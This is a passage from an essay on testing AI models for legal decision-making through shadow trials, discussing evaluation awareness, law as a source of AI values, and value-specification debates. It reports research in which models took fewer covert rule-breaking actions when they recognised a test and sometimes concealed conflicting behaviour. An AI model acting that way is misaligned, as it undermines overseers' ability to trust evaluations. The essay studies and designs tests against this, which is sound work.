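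To learn how a model changes its judges' decisions, a court can add a second stage after the shadow trial. Each judge records a provisional decision in every case, sees the model's answer in a randomly chosen half of them, and then makes a final decision in all of them. Reviewers who don't know which cases were in which half check the provisional and final decisions. This would show how often judges changed their minds and whether the changes were improvements, although a judge who has written down a provisional view may hold to it more firmly than one who reads the model's draft first. The Pakistani trial shows that a judiciary will agree to random assignment, which had probably been the biggest obstacle.

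### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that during one of OpenAI's training runs, the model's written reasoning more often mentioned that the situation was probably a test. Their experiments, mainly on the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, also indicated that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they recognised a test. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also cites research in which models sometimes concealed that their behaviour conflicted with what people wanted of them.

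This finding means that good behaviour in a trial doesn't prove a model will behave well afterwards, but it doesn't show that a model would decide an asylum case differently in a shadow trial. Apollo and OpenAI were testing whether models break rules in secret, and an asylum decision gives a model no obvious reason to hide anything. A shadow trial also gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than most tests do, because the files come from real people.

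The instructions could easily reveal that this is a shadow trial, for example by telling the model that its decision will have no effect. The tribunal should use the same prompt and file format that it would use after the trial. It can also test whether such clues matter by running each file with and without a sentence that says the exercise is only for research. If the verdict changes no more often than it does between two identical runs, the sentence probably has no effect. Other clues that nobody thought to vary could still affect the verdict, so the tribunal should keep checking after it starts using the model, for example by having a second judge decide a random 5% of cases without seeing the model's answer.

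The company that sells the model may also behave differently during a test. Ho and Martin want courts to negotiate contracts that limit a supplier's ability to give judges a different product from everyone else's. They note that Uber once identified police regulators and showed them a simulated version of its app, with cars that never arrived.

### Understanding the law and acting on it

Some researchers have more ambitious hopes for models that can predict legal decisions. Nay argues in *Law Informs Code* (2022) that law can teach AI systems what people want from them, an idea he returned to in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* (2025). Nay, who founded Norm Ai, starts from the fact that nobody can list in advance everything a system should or shouldn't do.

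Parties to a contract and legislators have the same difficulty, and they often deal with it by using standards, such as "reasonable care", that people can apply to situations nobody foresaw. Nay gives the example of a driver who obeys a speed limit of 60 miles an hour and so gets a dying passenger to hospital too late. A driver told only to drive reasonably could have gone faster. Nay proposes that an AI system learn how to serve a particular person from contract law and the duties of trustees, and learn what it mustn't do to everyone else in the process from public law.

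He considers law a better source of society's values than ethics because democracies have an accepted way to make and amend laws, whereas philosophers have no accepted way to settle their disputes. Developers could also check what an AI system has learned about the law by testing it on millions of simulated cases, much as financial advisers have to show that they know the relevant law. A shadow trial would be a slower but more realistic version of that test.

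Nay put the case to AI safety researchers in an online essay, *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work as well as people. One commenter objected that such a system is very unlikely to care what humans want by default, so getting it to understand what they want isn't the lethal difficulty. A fraudster who preys on heirs may know exactly how a probate judge would divide an estate, and he would do very well in a shadow trial even though this knowledge makes him better at fraud.

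Another commenter agreed that getting a system to care may be the hardest part, but pointed to several researchers who treat specifying human values as a serious, separate problem. A third thought that any AGI would understand democratic law anyway, so teaching it would hardly reduce the danger. Nay replied that many legal standards exist only in experts' heads, and that people would still have to verify what a system had understood. GPT-5's perfect score on the choice-of-law question later gave the critic some support, though a technical question with two possible answers is much easier than deciding what a trustee owes a beneficiary.

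The objection is right about what a shadow trial measures. The model writes "grant" or "refuse" and its answer has no effect, so the trial can't show what the model would do if the law stood in the way of a goal of its own. Researchers could test that separately by having a model manage a simulated pension fund, instructing it to increase the firm's fees, and checking whether it puts clients into bad investments that it correctly called illegal when asked. Nay also suggests testing behaviour in simulations. Evaluation awareness is a particular concern in such tests, though, since the model might behave well only because the pension fund looks fake.

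### Have language models made values easy to specify?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that the distinction between understanding values and caring about them omits the step of stating those values in a form that people can inspect and a machine can use. A system that understands the values might still lie about them or stay silent.

Barnett's argument concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, once imagined a person who wishes for his mother to get out of a burning building, and a genie who obliges by throwing her out of it. The person hadn't specified that she should survive. Barnett takes this and other MIRI writings to mean that human values would be hard to specify because they are so complex. He points out that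 anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad and get an answer about as sound as an average person's. He concludes that specifying human values is easier than MIRI had suggested, though he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the answers.

Barnett summarises MIRI's side as replying that the argument was always about getting an AI to care. He quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who says he has long thought that most of the problem is pointing a powerful system at any goal at all, rather than choosing the goal. Barnett answers with older statements, including Soares's 2016 remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

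Critics argue that a description of human values may be good enough for answering questions but still fail when a powerful system searches for the option that scores highest by that description. Suppose a model rates 1,000 ways to settle a family's dispute over an estate. It gives 990 of them the same rating an expert would, none higher than 8 out of 10. The other ten are terrible, but the model rates them all 10. It agrees with the expert on 99% of the plans, yet a system that carries out the top-rated plan will always choose a terrible one.

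Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand much better than human judgement, and he notes that Yudkowsky's own story implies a human-level standard. This is a fair objection to the claim that nobody could specify ordinary values at all, but the estate example shows why it doesn't settle whether a specification is safe to optimise. Barnett's "average person" is also a bigger assumption than it seems, because models match Western publics much more closely than others. A shadow trial would be a good test of his narrower claim, because it compares a model's answer with what a competent person would decide about a new and messy case. For a system that acts, researchers would also need experts to check the options it rates highest, not just a random sample.

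### Whose judgement should count?

So far the experts have supplied the standard, and one could reasonably ask why. Judges have a good claim to do so in legal cases, even if they aren't wise, because the law gives them authority, they usually have to explain their decisions, and a higher court can reverse them. But they can still use their power against the public's wishes. Developers now face the same questions that, according to Caputo, most legal theory of the past century tried to answer: how judges should decide cases that legislators hadn't foreseen, and whose values should guide them.

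When citizens and judges disagree, the right standard depends on the legal question. The law often already relies on lay people's views to decide what is reasonable. If a statute sets a deadline that most citizens think is cruel, a court should still apply it, and citizens can elect legislators who will change it. The hardest cases are those in which judges depart from the statute, as many did in the American experiments. A model that copies those judges also departs from the law that elected legislators wrote, so Nay's argument supports following the statute instead.

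Nay's argument depends on the law being democratic. In a country whose courts imprison the government's critics, 95% agreement with the judges would be a reason not to use the model. He suggests looking for principles that legal systems share across cultures. That may help with murder and theft, but it can't settle cases in which the systems differ, such as a daughter's share of her father's estate. The people who live under a family law should decide whether it is just.

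Ethicists have a weaker claim to authority, because nobody appointed them to decide and nobody can appeal against their views. Their training makes them good at noticing considerations that others miss, so their agreement with a model is evidence that its advice is competent. But that agreement doesn't give the model the authority to tell, for example, a man in Lagos how much of his salary he owes his parents.

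*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that most methods for shaping a model's values train it to follow a company's policies or to satisfy individual users, so the usual alternative to experts is one of these rather than the public. Ho and Martin make a related point that judges who ask a model what a word ordinarily means could quietly transfer influence over the law to the model's developers. Unlike those developers, judges have to defend their decisions in public.

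The tribunal could reveal any conflict by giving a sample of its files to both a second judge and a panel of citizens. Suppose the citizens would grant asylum in 60% of those cases and the judges in 40%. The tribunal should publish both figures so that legislators can decide whether the law needs to change. Meanwhile, it should continue to apply the existing law and not adjust the model towards a compromise between the two figures.
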